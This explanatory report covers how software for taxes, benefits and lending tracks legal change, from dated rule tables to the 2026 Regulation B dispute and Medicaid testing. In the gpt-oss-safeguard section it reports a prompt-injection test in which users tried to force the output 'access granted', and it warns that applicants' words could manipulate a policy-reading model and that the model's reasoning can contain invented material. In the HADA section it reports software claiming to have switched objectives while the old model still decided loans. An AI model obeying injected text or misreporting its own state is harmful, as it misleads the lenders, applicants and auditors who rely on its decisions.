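In the OpenFisca example, a request for January 2022 also returns 30%, because each rate applies until someone enters a later one. That is correct if the law has stayed the same since 2017, but if it changed in 2020 and nobody entered the change, the software would still return 30% without warning. *Legislation parameters* shows an older OpenFisca format that stored an end date with each value. For example, the full rate of one French social levy was 3.8% from 1998 to the end of 2004, then 4.2% until the end of 2014. End dates help only if the software stops when the last value has expired instead of reusing it. In the savings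 table, a claim on 1 April 2027 should go to an officer until someone confirms the new limit.

A formula can have the correct dates and still be wrong. In an example on the same OpenFisca page, from 2017 the tax no longer applies to the first 1,000 of a monthly salary. The printed code takes the smaller of (salary − 1,000) and zero when it should take the larger, so someone earning 3,000 would owe nothing and someone earning 500 would owe −150. This is a teaching example, not a live tax, but a reviewer who checked only the dates would have missed the error.

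Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, makes that kind of slip easier to spot by putting each passage of law in the same document as its code. Catala's *Tutorial: computing your taxes* says that finding the code to update when the law changes is "trivial". That is a little optimistic, because someone still has to paste in the new text, and an amendment to one statute can change the meaning of an unamended passage in another, for example by redefining "income".

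Catala also follows the way lawyers draft. Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, uses the example of section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the gain on selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The section caps the exempt gain at $250,000, with exceptions such as a higher cap for many married couples. A Catala programmer writes the general rule and attaches each exception separately, so an amendment to one exception changes one block of code. According to Catala's page on OCaml, a software site, the language's designers worked with legal professionals so that lawyers could review the code themselves. When the designers translated France's family benefits, they found a bug in the official software through ordinary use of the method, though any careful rereading of an old program might also have found one.

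A table of dated rules needs a budget and an owner for as long as anyone relies on it. Mes Aides, a French government website that estimated people's benefits, ran on OpenFisca. Tensions within the government ended the official site despite its many users, according to Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, though the original simulator survives at another address.

### Models that read the policy with each case

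Much policy is prose that is hard to turn into a table. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that apply such text, meant mainly for moderating online content. The developer supplies a written policy with each item, and the model returns a classification and its reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating.

A conventional classifier infers the policy from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. When the policy changes, developers need to label new examples, as Tencent did, and retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives the policy as text, they edit that text. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and often launches a product under a strict policy that it adjusts as it learns about the risks. OpenAI says updating the policy this way takes less time than retraining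 a classifier.

Measured accuracy is mixed. These results come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

| Model | Every policy judged correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
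| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

For the first column of results, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model matched the reference label under all of them. The technical report doesn't give the number of policies. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that broke the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking items that the model flagged).

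The figures date from October 2025, and newer models may well do better. OpenAI also did not test what matters most here, which is whether a model changes its answers correctly when a clause changes. A lender could test this by running the same applications under the old and new wording and checking that the decisions that change are the ones the new clause should affect.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that works from the policy text. A sensible compromise would be to use the model that works from the text from the day a rule changes, and train a classifier once enough correct labels exist.

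The other drawback is cost. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing. To save time and money, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content gets the slower reading. Those classifiers learned from examples, so editing the policy does not change what they pass on. If a bank sent only applications from heavily indebted people to its policy reader, for example, the reader would never see many of the applications affected by a new rule on gambling income.

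An auditor can't rely on the model's written reasoning either. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy supplied. Applicants could also manipulate the model, because their words go into it along with the policy. In one test, a user tried to make the models produce the phrase "access granted" against their instructions. The larger safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the models they were based on. OpenAI ran this test as a chat, which isn't the intended use, so the rates could be quite different for a letter attached to a loan application.

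### Old law in the model's memory

Language models also learn much of the law during training, which stops on some date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured the effect of this cutoff with questions about German statutes. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email on 20 February 2025. The objection had to be in writing and signed until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. A model that learned the old rule will wrongly answer that the tenant's objection is invalid.

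They put 115 questions of this kind, all about amendments after 1 November 2024, to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7:

| Where the model got the law | Correct outcome | Full marks for applying the right version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 24–40% | 5–14% |
| Web search | 47–63% | 17–56% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83–87% | 70–75% |

ChatGPT-5.1 knew less than its 40% score suggests, because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing would get about half of those right. Answering from memory, neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any question. Both were instructed to decline if they lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. A newer model will know these amendments, but it will have the same trouble with laws passed after its own training ends.

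The software finds the date in the question, discards every version of the statute not in force then, and searches the rest. When Prior and colleagues removed this filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially. Even with the filter, roughly one outcome in seven was wrong, and only about half the answers earned full marks for reasoning. That may be good enough to help a lawyer who checks the result, but it is too many errors for a system that refuses loans without human review.

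### Finding the version in force

The German results do not show why some answers still used the wrong version. The search may have missed the right text, or the model may have had it and answered from memory anyway. An experiment on French tax law helps to separate these two explanations. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 dated versions of tax provisions, including some that take effect as late as 2031. Successive versions of an article are often nearly identical except for numbers such as tax rates, so a search for similar wording cannot tell them apart. For example, Article 219 of the tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022.

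The researchers asked eleven models 209 questions about figures that applied on a stated date. On average, the models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when they could consult the current tax code and 98.3% when they could search its dated versions. The first two scores were almost bound to be low, because the researchers had kept only questions that every model had failed in advance and, as they point out, the current text did not contain the answer to 208 of the 209. The 98.3% is more informative, as is the 99.1% the models reached when given the right version directly.

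A model with the right text in front of it will therefore almost always copy the right figure. This suggests that the remaining German errors come more from faulty searches, or from the difficulty of applying a rule to facts, than from models relying on what they remember instead of the text. The evidence is not conclusive, because the French questions concerned obscure allowances and tariffs, about which the models had little memory to override. The right text was also easier to find than it would be in real cases, because 84% of the questions named the article, whereas a loan application does not name the statute that governs it.

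In the French test, the current law was the wrong one to apply, as happens whenever someone appeals or an organisation corrects old decisions. Prior and colleagues also tested this. In one of their questions, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The legal cap on damages was then €1 million and later rose to €1.5 million, so a model using today's statute would award too much. Web search was a poor remedy. Models with web search scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher on cases since late 2014 than on older ones, and on questions about a single provision ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than without it. An organisation that must decide under old law needs its own archive of the law, with the dates each version applied.

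Cymbler and colleagues object that the German study used another language model to mark the answers, since that model could share the bias towards current law. They instead used a program that checks for the exact number. The objection has some merit, because a legal expert who re-marked 192 of the German answers agreed less closely with the marking model on answers from memory and web search than on the rest. But the marking model had a reference answer to compare with, and the gap between 40% and 83% is too large for marking errors to explain.

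### Vague wording and discretion

Even the right policy text can be open to interpretation. Suppose a bank's policy requires "stable income", and its model approves a certain freelance designer in 70% of runs. Two applicants with this designer's record would get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Developers can make the model always give its most likely answer, but a slightly different description of the same income might still change the decision. Tempest-Walters reports that a model acting as judge gave the same policy scores in two runs on a small set of cases, which is some evidence that the model is consistent but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

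Kolt and colleagues suggest interpreting unclear instructions with the methods that courts use on unclear statutes. A model told to "respect privacy", for example, could compare the case with earlier ones and consider the instruction's purpose. They concede that law is often indeterminate and that these methods are a partial solution. A bank could similarly attach a dozen decided cases to its policy. It would have to review those cases whenever the policy changed, or they would reintroduce the old standard.

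The bank could also replace "stable income" with "the same employer for 12 months". Every run would then give the same result, but the bank would refuse a freelancer with ten years of good income. A board may accept that trade-off in its own policy.

An agency cannot make the same trade-off when a statute gives officials a choice. The introduction to Catala urges caution about automating anything beyond the computation of taxes and benefits. Cancelling a payment as a penalty in Australia falls outside that limit, because the decision is not a computation even though it is part of a benefits system. A dated rule would have cancelled payments automatically until 7 April 2022, then from 8 April would have continued the payments and referred the same cases to an officer.

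Code that tries to reproduce the officer's judgement, for instance by sparing anyone who turned up later the same day, handles the government's own example but misses every circumstance the programmer didn't list. Models that read policy can remove discretion in the same way. If the text says an official "may cancel" and the model can only answer "cancel" or "continue", it will pick one. Developers need to let it answer "refer to an officer" as well.

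### From a business goal to a setting

When a board changes its risk appetite, there is no statute to retrieve. HADA, which places language-model agents around a credit model, was partly an attempt to pass such changes on to the software. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta wanted executives to be able to restate a quarterly goal in ordinary language and have it automatically converted into daily settings for thousands of algorithms within hours.

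The HADA demonstration was much smaller. The prototype had one working decision tool, a decision tree trained on 614 public loan records with an added ZIP code field. In the scripted dialogues, a business manager asks to switch the goal from winning customers to minimising credit risk. The software replies that it has switched the objective and opens a ticket for the data scientists. One of them then builds a new version of the model, and the manager approves it, turning down an offer of further checks. People did all the work of translating the new goal into a model, while HADA passed on the messages and kept the log.

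The software's answer is misleading because the old version kept deciding loans under the old goal until the new version went live. A bank that took the date from the dialogue would record no lag.

The new goal also caused the ZIP code problem. The data scientist had added the field because it reduced expected losses, as the manager had asked. The bank's list of sensitive attributes covered gender, religion, age, ethnic origin and eight others, but not ZIP codes, and the issue was raised only when a customer complained. In the script, a loan applicant also confirms their gender and marital status before the decision, and nobody questions this, although gender was already on the list.

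Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta leave the task of translating goals automatically to future research and acknowledge that the design needs stress testing at scale. A language model could not derive a threshold just from the script's instruction to minimise credit risk, because a bank could do that by lending to nobody.

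## When the law is contested or differs by place

In Australia, Parliament changed one word of a statute and the agencies carried on as before. In the United States, the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act stayed the same, but in 2026 the federal agency responsible for it announced that it now reads the Act as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Courts may reject that reading, and several states apply a stricter standard. Each lender has to decide which reading its software should follow, for which loans, and how it would switch back.

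### Disparate impact and the less discriminatory alternative

Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Refusing someone credit because of their race is disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). From 1977, Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must apply the Act, applied the idea to credit under the name "effects test".

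Suppose a lender refuses all mortgages below $100,000, and this excludes more Black applicants than white ones. Under the effects test, the lender had to show a legitimate business need, perhaps that small loans don't cover their processing costs. It could still lose if it could have met that need equally well "by means that are less disparate in their impact". Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative, and a higher fee on small loans might be one. The quoted phrase is from the old official commentary, and appears in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group.

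For a credit model, the lender looks for an alternative model. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. One might rely on how long applicants have owned a home, and another on whether they have paid their rent on time, which lets renters show that they are reliable.

### Building the gap into a model

A lender can make this search part of training by adding a fairness term to the loss function:

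loss = prediction error + w × gap between groups

With w = 0, the lender trains the model for accuracy alone. A higher w trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. Alternatively, the lender can train many models for accuracy alone, discard those that are clearly less accurate than the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap from the rest.

Suppose a lender tests three models on 10,000 past borrowers, half from each of two groups. Each model would approve 9,000 of them.

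| Model | Wrong predictions | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 (10.0%) | 93% | 87% | 6 points |
| B | 1,010 (10.1%) | 91.5% | 88.5% | 3 points |
| C | 1,100 (11.0%) | 90.5% | 89.5% | 1 point |

At w = 0.1, the losses are 10.6 for A, 10.4 for B and 11.1 for C, so the lender picks B. No statute sets a value for w, and the lender would pick A if w were below about 0.03 and C if w were above 0.45.

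The other method also leads to B. An error rate measured on 10,000 people varies by about 0.3 percentage points by chance, so this test can't distinguish A from B on accuracy, but C is worse. If a good loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,400, B costs $30,000 more than A because of its five extra defaulters and five extra wrongful refusals. C costs $300,000 more than A. Under the effects test, a lender that knew about B would struggle to defend A. It could more easily reject C, which does not meet the business need "as well".

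The lender also has to choose which gap to measure. If 93% of group 1 and 91% of group 2 would repay, a model that made no mistakes would still have a 2-point gap in approvals. To get a smaller gap, as C does, a model has to refuse some good borrowers in group 1 or accept some defaulters in group 2. The lender could instead compare how many good borrowers each model refuses in each group, and on that measure the perfect model would have no gap.

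### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B for most lenders. On 22 April 2026, it published a rule removing the regulation's effects test, effective 21 July. A year earlier, an executive order had told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

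CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on statutory wording. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it treated the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" as central because the phrase refers to the result of an action, not the motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids a lender to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and the other grounds. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which the CFPB considers too weak to outweigh the text.

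Critics reply that the Supreme Court applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, which also lacks the phrase. This is probably their best argument, because that section closely resembles the credit statute. The CFPB answers that the housing section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless unless disparate impact counted, and that the credit statute contains no similar sign.

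Several commenters pointed to the credit statute's provision on punitive damages. It requires courts to consider how far the lender's violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB replied that the word may refer to degrees of intent, from purposeful to reckless. A simpler answer is that lenders can also break the statute's notice rules by accident, so the word has a use whether or not the statute covers unintentional discrimination.

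Precedent gives the critics some support. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the Act with little analysis, and two more have assumed such claims are possible. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows them. NCLC argues that regulators of both parties are unlikely to have misread the statute for fifty years while Congress repeatedly amended it without overriding their reading.

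The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The CFPB worries that fear of liability leads lenders to avoid useful innovations, including AI models that could widen access to credit. Its critics worry that a law requiring proof of intent will miss harm from these models, because a model can start charging people for their address without anyone intending it, as in the earlier example of a forbidden input.

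The CFPB's reading does not bind the courts. A 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so a borrower can still bring a disparate impact claim under the Act and ask the judge to reject the new regulation.

### What still applies

Intentional discrimination remains unlawful under the Act, even when a lender disguises it with neutral criteria. The new commentary covers criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic, if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender breaks this rule if it selects ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants, but not if its model comes to rely on ZIP codes without the lender intending it. The rule is harder to apply when a lender discovers this reliance and keeps using the model. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical gaps alone do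 not prove intent, but it left that question to the courts.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims on home loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations, which date back to a 2013 rule (HUD, 2026), but it appears not to have finalised the proposal. If HUD finalised it, courts would have to decide cases without HUD's test for who must prove what, according to *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026). The liability comes from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

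As NCLC points out, the housing statute covers not only mortgages but also home equity lines and loans for improving or maintaining a home. A personal loan could therefore fall under it if the customer is fixing a roof, but not if the money is for a holiday. The software needs the loan's purpose as an input to determine which standard applies. Car dealers that lend are another special case, because the Federal Reserve, not the CFPB, writes the credit regulation for most of them.

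For credit cards and most personal loans, much depends on the state. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator maintains that its state's law does cover it, according to Ballard Spahr's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains In Effect* (2026). The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability, and says a similar effort in Delaware stalled. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

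New Jersey finalised detailed rules on disparate impact on 15 December 2025. FairPlay, which sells fair lending software, says they cover employment and housing. A credit card lender should therefore have a lawyer check whether the rules, or the state's other laws, apply to its product.

A July 2025 settlement with Massachusetts requires a student loan company to run fair lending tests on all its AI underwriting models and set up an internal team to oversee them, according to Paul Hastings' *Disparate Impact Lives Massachusetts Attacks AI in Lending*. The settlement binds only that company and is not a court ruling, but it gives other lenders an idea of what the state's attorney general expects.

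Under the new CFPB rule, any bank that makes home loans or lends in one of the stricter states would still have some legal duty to test its algorithms for accidental bias. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* overstates the change by reporting that banks would no longer have this duty.

### The lawsuits

On 27 May 2026, two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two firms that help lenders test for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington. They argue that the agency misread the Act, violated rulemaking procedure and had an invalidly appointed acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). A judge who accepted just one procedural argument could cancel the rule without deciding what the Act means. The effects test would then return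 to the regulation, and the CFPB could try again to remove it.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. They also object to the rule's weaker ban on discouraging applicants and its new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) by NCLC, one of the two organisations representing them. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

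### Using race to build a model

A lender needs information about race to measure a racial gap, and critics of disparate impact see this as the main problem. The CFPB argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to look at the racial results of their policies and then adjust the policies, which may mean treating similar people differently because of race. It says a law that forces lenders to do this may conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

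In the example, switching from model A to model B approves 75 fewer people in group 1 and 75 more in group 2. Someone in group 1 whom A would have approved could complain that the lender chose B because of race. The lender could reply that B does not use race as an input and applies the same formula to every applicant. It could add that B is as accurate as A, and that nobody is entitled to A's particular mistakes. That reply is persuasive for B but weaker for C, because choosing C would mean accepting many more mistakes to narrow the gap.

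Opponents of the CFPB's rule add that lenders, unlike universities, do not have a fixed number of places to fill. That is true of a lender that can fund every good loan, but less true when a board has capped the overall default rate or the number of large mortgages, since approving one applicant may then mean refusing another.

Choosing between finished models is probably easier to defend than using a fairness term, which makes group membership affect every adjustment during training. A lender choosing between finished models consults group membership only once, at the end, and can point to an accuracy test that both models passed. But race still influences which model the lender uses. An objector could also cite the word "advantaging" in the new commentary and argue that a lender that added rent payments to its model to help one group had designed a proxy. The lender would answer that rent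 payments predict repayment. Courts have not yet settled how the new wording applies to either method.

Outside mortgages, lenders rarely know an applicant's race and often estimate it from surname and address, which is called proxy analysis. Errors in these estimates hide part of the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 60% of another of the same size, and its estimates are right 80% of the time. It will measure approval rates of 68% and 62%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

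Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using proxy analysis to check their own compliance. It declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved, but it did not forbid the practice. One commenter noted that Congress amended the Act in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves, which suggests that measuring, at least, is legally safe.

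### Four ways to respond

A lender that keeps the fairness term or model B can use one model nationwide and meet the stricter standards. Doing so costs $3 per applicant in the example. FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* advises lenders to avoid abrupt changes to their fair lending policies. The main risk is a claim of intentional discrimination from people who would have done better under model A. Federal regulators may also be unsympathetic, given the CFPB's concern about balancing by race. The lender can reduce the risk by keeping w low and recording the test that found the two models equally accurate.

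Removing the term fits the current federal regulation and avoids that claim. It may also make the model slightly more accurate. But the lender would still face disparate impact claims over home loans and under state law. A plaintiff could use model B, kept in the lender's archive, as very strong evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the lender knew about it.

A third choice is to run different versions by state and product. The dated table from the previous section then needs columns for both:

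| Product | Place | Effects test applies? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home improvement loan | All states | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | B |
| Credit card | New York | Yes, according to the state regulator | B |
| Credit card | Mississippi | Not under Regulation B since 21 July 2026 | A |
| Credit card | A state whose law is unclear | Counsel to decide | B until then |

This follows each law closely, and a court ruling or a new state law changes only the rows it affects. The lender can train both versions on national data, so a small state does not need a separate model. However, two people with identical finances on either side of a state border may get different decisions, which is hard to explain to the one who is refused. The lender also has to decide how to treat an applicant who moves to another state partway through the application. And its use of B in New York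 shows that it could have used B elsewhere.

Finally, a lender can keep measuring the gap but train and select its models for accuracy alone. No formula then depends on race, and the lender finds out if the gap grows. Where the effects test still applies, measurement alone will not satisfy it, because the lender may have to adopt a better alternative. The lender also builds up a record of gaps it saw and did not address, which a plaintiff may use as evidence of intent. Not measuring would avoid that record, but it would leave the lender with no account of its own if a plaintiff later commissioned the same analysis.

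To compare keeping B with switching to A, let p be the chance of losing a disparate impact claim after the switch, and q the chance of losing a claim from the other side after keeping B. If either loss would cost $2 million and B costs $30,000 more to run over the same period, keeping B is cheaper when

p × 2,000,000 > q × 2,000,000 + 30,000

so p has to exceed q by only 1.5 percentage points. The cost in accuracy barely matters here, and the choice depends on which claim is more likely to succeed. For a lender with customers in many states, p currently looks larger, because state officials and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. A lender that issues only credit cards, in states with no clear effects test, has a better case for measuring without optimising. The calculation applies only where the law is uncertain. On a mortgage, the lender has to meet the Fair Housing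 Act whatever it costs.

### Who decides, and how to go back

The lender should name one person, probably its head of legal or compliance, to decide which reading of the law the software follows and answer to the board for that decision. Otherwise, a data scientist will make the choice by setting w. The traceability table from the Australian example needs an extra column for the chosen reading, because quoting the enacted words is not enough when the same words have had two official readings in one year.

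The entry should give the reading, the products and states it covers, the reasons for it, and the events that would reopen it. For this rule, those events include a decision in either lawsuit, a final HUD rule, a new state law and a change of administration. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026) observes that lenders want rules that last beyond an election cycle, but lenders can't count on getting them.

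A lender that switches to A should keep B ready to use again by storing the model, its threshold, its value of w, the training data and the code that estimated group membership, along with a tested rollback procedure. B also needs updating, because appeals could last for years and a model from 2026 may predict poorly by the time they end. The lender can refit B whenever it refits A, and run it on new applications without acting on the results.

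If a court cancelled the rule, the lender could also use the background scores to list every applicant since 21 July 2026 whom A refused and B would have approved.

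## Testing the change and applying it from the right date

After changing its system, an organisation has to check that the new version follows the new standard and that every case gets the version that applies to it. Dozens of American states are now doing this for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 federal law will require many adults to work, study or volunteer to qualify.

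### Writing tests from the legal text

Testers should write their test cases from the law before they read the code. A programmer who misreads "at least 80 hours" as "more than 80 hours" will write a condition that looks reasonable, and a tester who has just read that condition may copy the mistake into the test's expected result.

According to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, people aged 19 to 64 can meet the requirement by doing 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, studying at least half-time, combining activities to reach 80 hours, or having a monthly income that reaches a set threshold. PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* lists some of the exemptions, which cover pregnant people, parents of children aged 13 or under, and people whose medical condition "significantly impairs" their ability to comply.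 If a state can't verify that someone complies or is exempt, it must tell them what it needs and give them 30 days to provide it.

A tester could start with these cases, all for a 40-year-old:

| Case | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of community service, no income | Covered | Covered |
| 79 hours of community service, no income | Covered | Not covered |
| 79 hours of paid work, income above the threshold | Covered | Covered |
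| No activity or income, youngest child is 13 | Covered | Covered |
| No activity or income, youngest child is 14 | Covered | Not covered |
| No activity or income, pregnant | Covered | Covered |
| 100 hours of paid work, income too high for Medicaid | Refused | Refused |

The cases on each side of a limit catch a wrong comparison, and the cases whose answers should stay the same catch a release that changes too much. The third row catches the error of reading the rule only as far as "80 hours". A real set of tests would be much longer. It would draw on the statute and on CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the federal rule that interprets it, because a summary leaves out conditions.

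If the tester took the expected answers from a state's existing business rules, which contain no work requirement, the old software would pass every test, as DEWR's software did in Australia.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends testing with scenarios that have a "known outcome" and having the policy owner lead the tests. Such tests alone would not have helped DEWR, whose policy team had misread its own amendment, so a lawyer should approve each expected answer. The guide also suggests asking outside organisations for scenarios that test a system's limits.

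### Running the old and new versions side by side

Test cases cover only the situations somebody thought of. To find others, an organisation can run the old and new versions of the system on the same past cases and examine every decision that differs.

Suppose a new law lowers the most that borrowers may spend on loan repayments from 40% of their income to 35%. A bank runs both versions of its software on 10,000 past applications:

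| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approved | 7,400 | 620 |
| Old version refused | 15 | 1,965 |

The bank should write down what it expects before it looks at the test results. A database query that doesn't use the lending software finds 600 applicants whom the old version approved with repayments above 35% of income. The new version should refuse those 600 and leave all other decisions unchanged.

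The new version makes 55 wrong decisions, but they almost cancel out in total approvals, which fall by about the right amount, from 8,020 to 7,415, a drop of 605. Only 590 of the 620 new refusals are on the list. The other 30 are mistakes, perhaps because the new version ignores a second applicant's income. It also still approves ten people on the list. The 15 new approvals are wrong too, because a stricter limit cannot turn a refusal into an approval. An engineer may have deleted another rule along with the old limit.

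Summary statistics can also miss such errors after release. At Santander's AI laboratory, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, propose that banks register policy amendments in advance and compare the observed behaviour of their AI agents with the expected behaviour. One measure they suggest is

M = 1 − D / ln 2

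where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. M is 1 when they match and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the bank applied it only to the shares of approvals and refusals, M would be above 0.999999 despite the 55 errors. The measure is better suited to detecting a broad shift, and the proposal is a research agenda that its authors have tried only in simulations.

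The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. To look for them, the bank can have a reviewer check a random sample of unchanged decisions against the law. If 300 cases contain no error, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (3 divided by 300). That still allows for as many as 74 errors among the 7,400 people both versions approved.

A result with no differences also needs an explanation. Either the new law affects none of these applicants or the software isn't applying it.

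Past cases may lack the facts that a new law depends on. Old Medicaid files, for example, may not show how many hours anyone volunteered, so testers have to invent cases for that condition. If a language model makes the decisions, the organisation should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs give different decisions in 2% of cases, random variation may also explain differences between the old and new versions in about 2% of cases.

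### Which date decides the version

Whether a new rule applies may depend on the date of an event, an application or a decision. Fannie Mae removed its 620 minimum for loan files created on or after a set date, while Santander used the date it received the full application. The 2025 US law also requires states to check most affected adults' eligibility every six months. According to *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations*, from NASDDDS, an association of state disability agencies, this begins with renewals scheduled on or after 1 January 2027. On that wording, a renewal scheduled for 20 December 2026 follows the old timetable even if staff finish it in January.

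Suppose a benefit for people who lose their jobs pays £100 a week. A new act cuts it to £80 for people who lose their jobs on or after 1 April. A transitional clause sets it at £90 for people who lost their jobs before that date but apply after 30 April.

| Applicant | Job lost | Applied | Decided | Correct weekly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 20 March | 28 March | 10 April | £100 |
| Ben | 20 March | 6 May | 15 May | £90 |
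| Carla | 3 April | 5 April | 10 April | £80 |

An officer decides Amira's and Carla's claims on the same day but under different versions. Ben lost his job on the same day as Amira, yet gets less because he applied late. Software that used the decision date would pay all three £80. If it used the application date and ignored the transitional clause, it would pay Amira and Carla correctly but underpay Ben by £10 a week. The correct version depends on when the person lost their job and when they applied, so the software has to store both dates. Testers should include cases with jobs lost on 31 March and 1 April, and applications made on 30 April and 1 May.

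Now suppose that on 1 June parliament restores the £100 rate for all jobs lost since 1 April. Carla's £80 was correct when the officer decided her claim, but the agency now owes her another £20 for each week since. If staff simply replace £80 with £100 in the table of rates, an auditor will think the officer made a mistake on 10 April. The table therefore needs to record both when each rate applies and when it became law. The auditor can then look up the law as it stood on 10April, while the payments team uses the current law.

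The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to find out at the design stage whether they will have to make backdated decisions.

Medicaid applicants may face a version of this problem in January 2027. America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, explains that applicants must have met the work requirement for at least the calendar month before they apply, and that states may ask for up to three months. Read literally, this rule would require someone applying in January to show 80 hours for December 2026, before the requirement began. Testers need a written answer on whether those earlier months count.

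### Staged release and rollback

Software companies often release a new version to a few users first. This works for an optional change, such as a lower mortgage stress rate. But when a statute takes effect for everyone on the same day, sending 5% of cases to the new version means the other 95% are still decided under the old law.

The organisation can stage a binding change before its effective date by running the new version on live cases without acting on the results. A bank that needs a regulator's approval must also allow time to get it. From the effective date, the new version makes the decisions, and for the first few weeks staff check refusals before they go out.

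Each stage needs enough cases to expose rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 500, a stage of 200 cases has a 33% chance of including at least one affected case. With 1,000 cases, the chance is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. Rare groups, such as veterans with disabilities, may not appear unless testers look for them.

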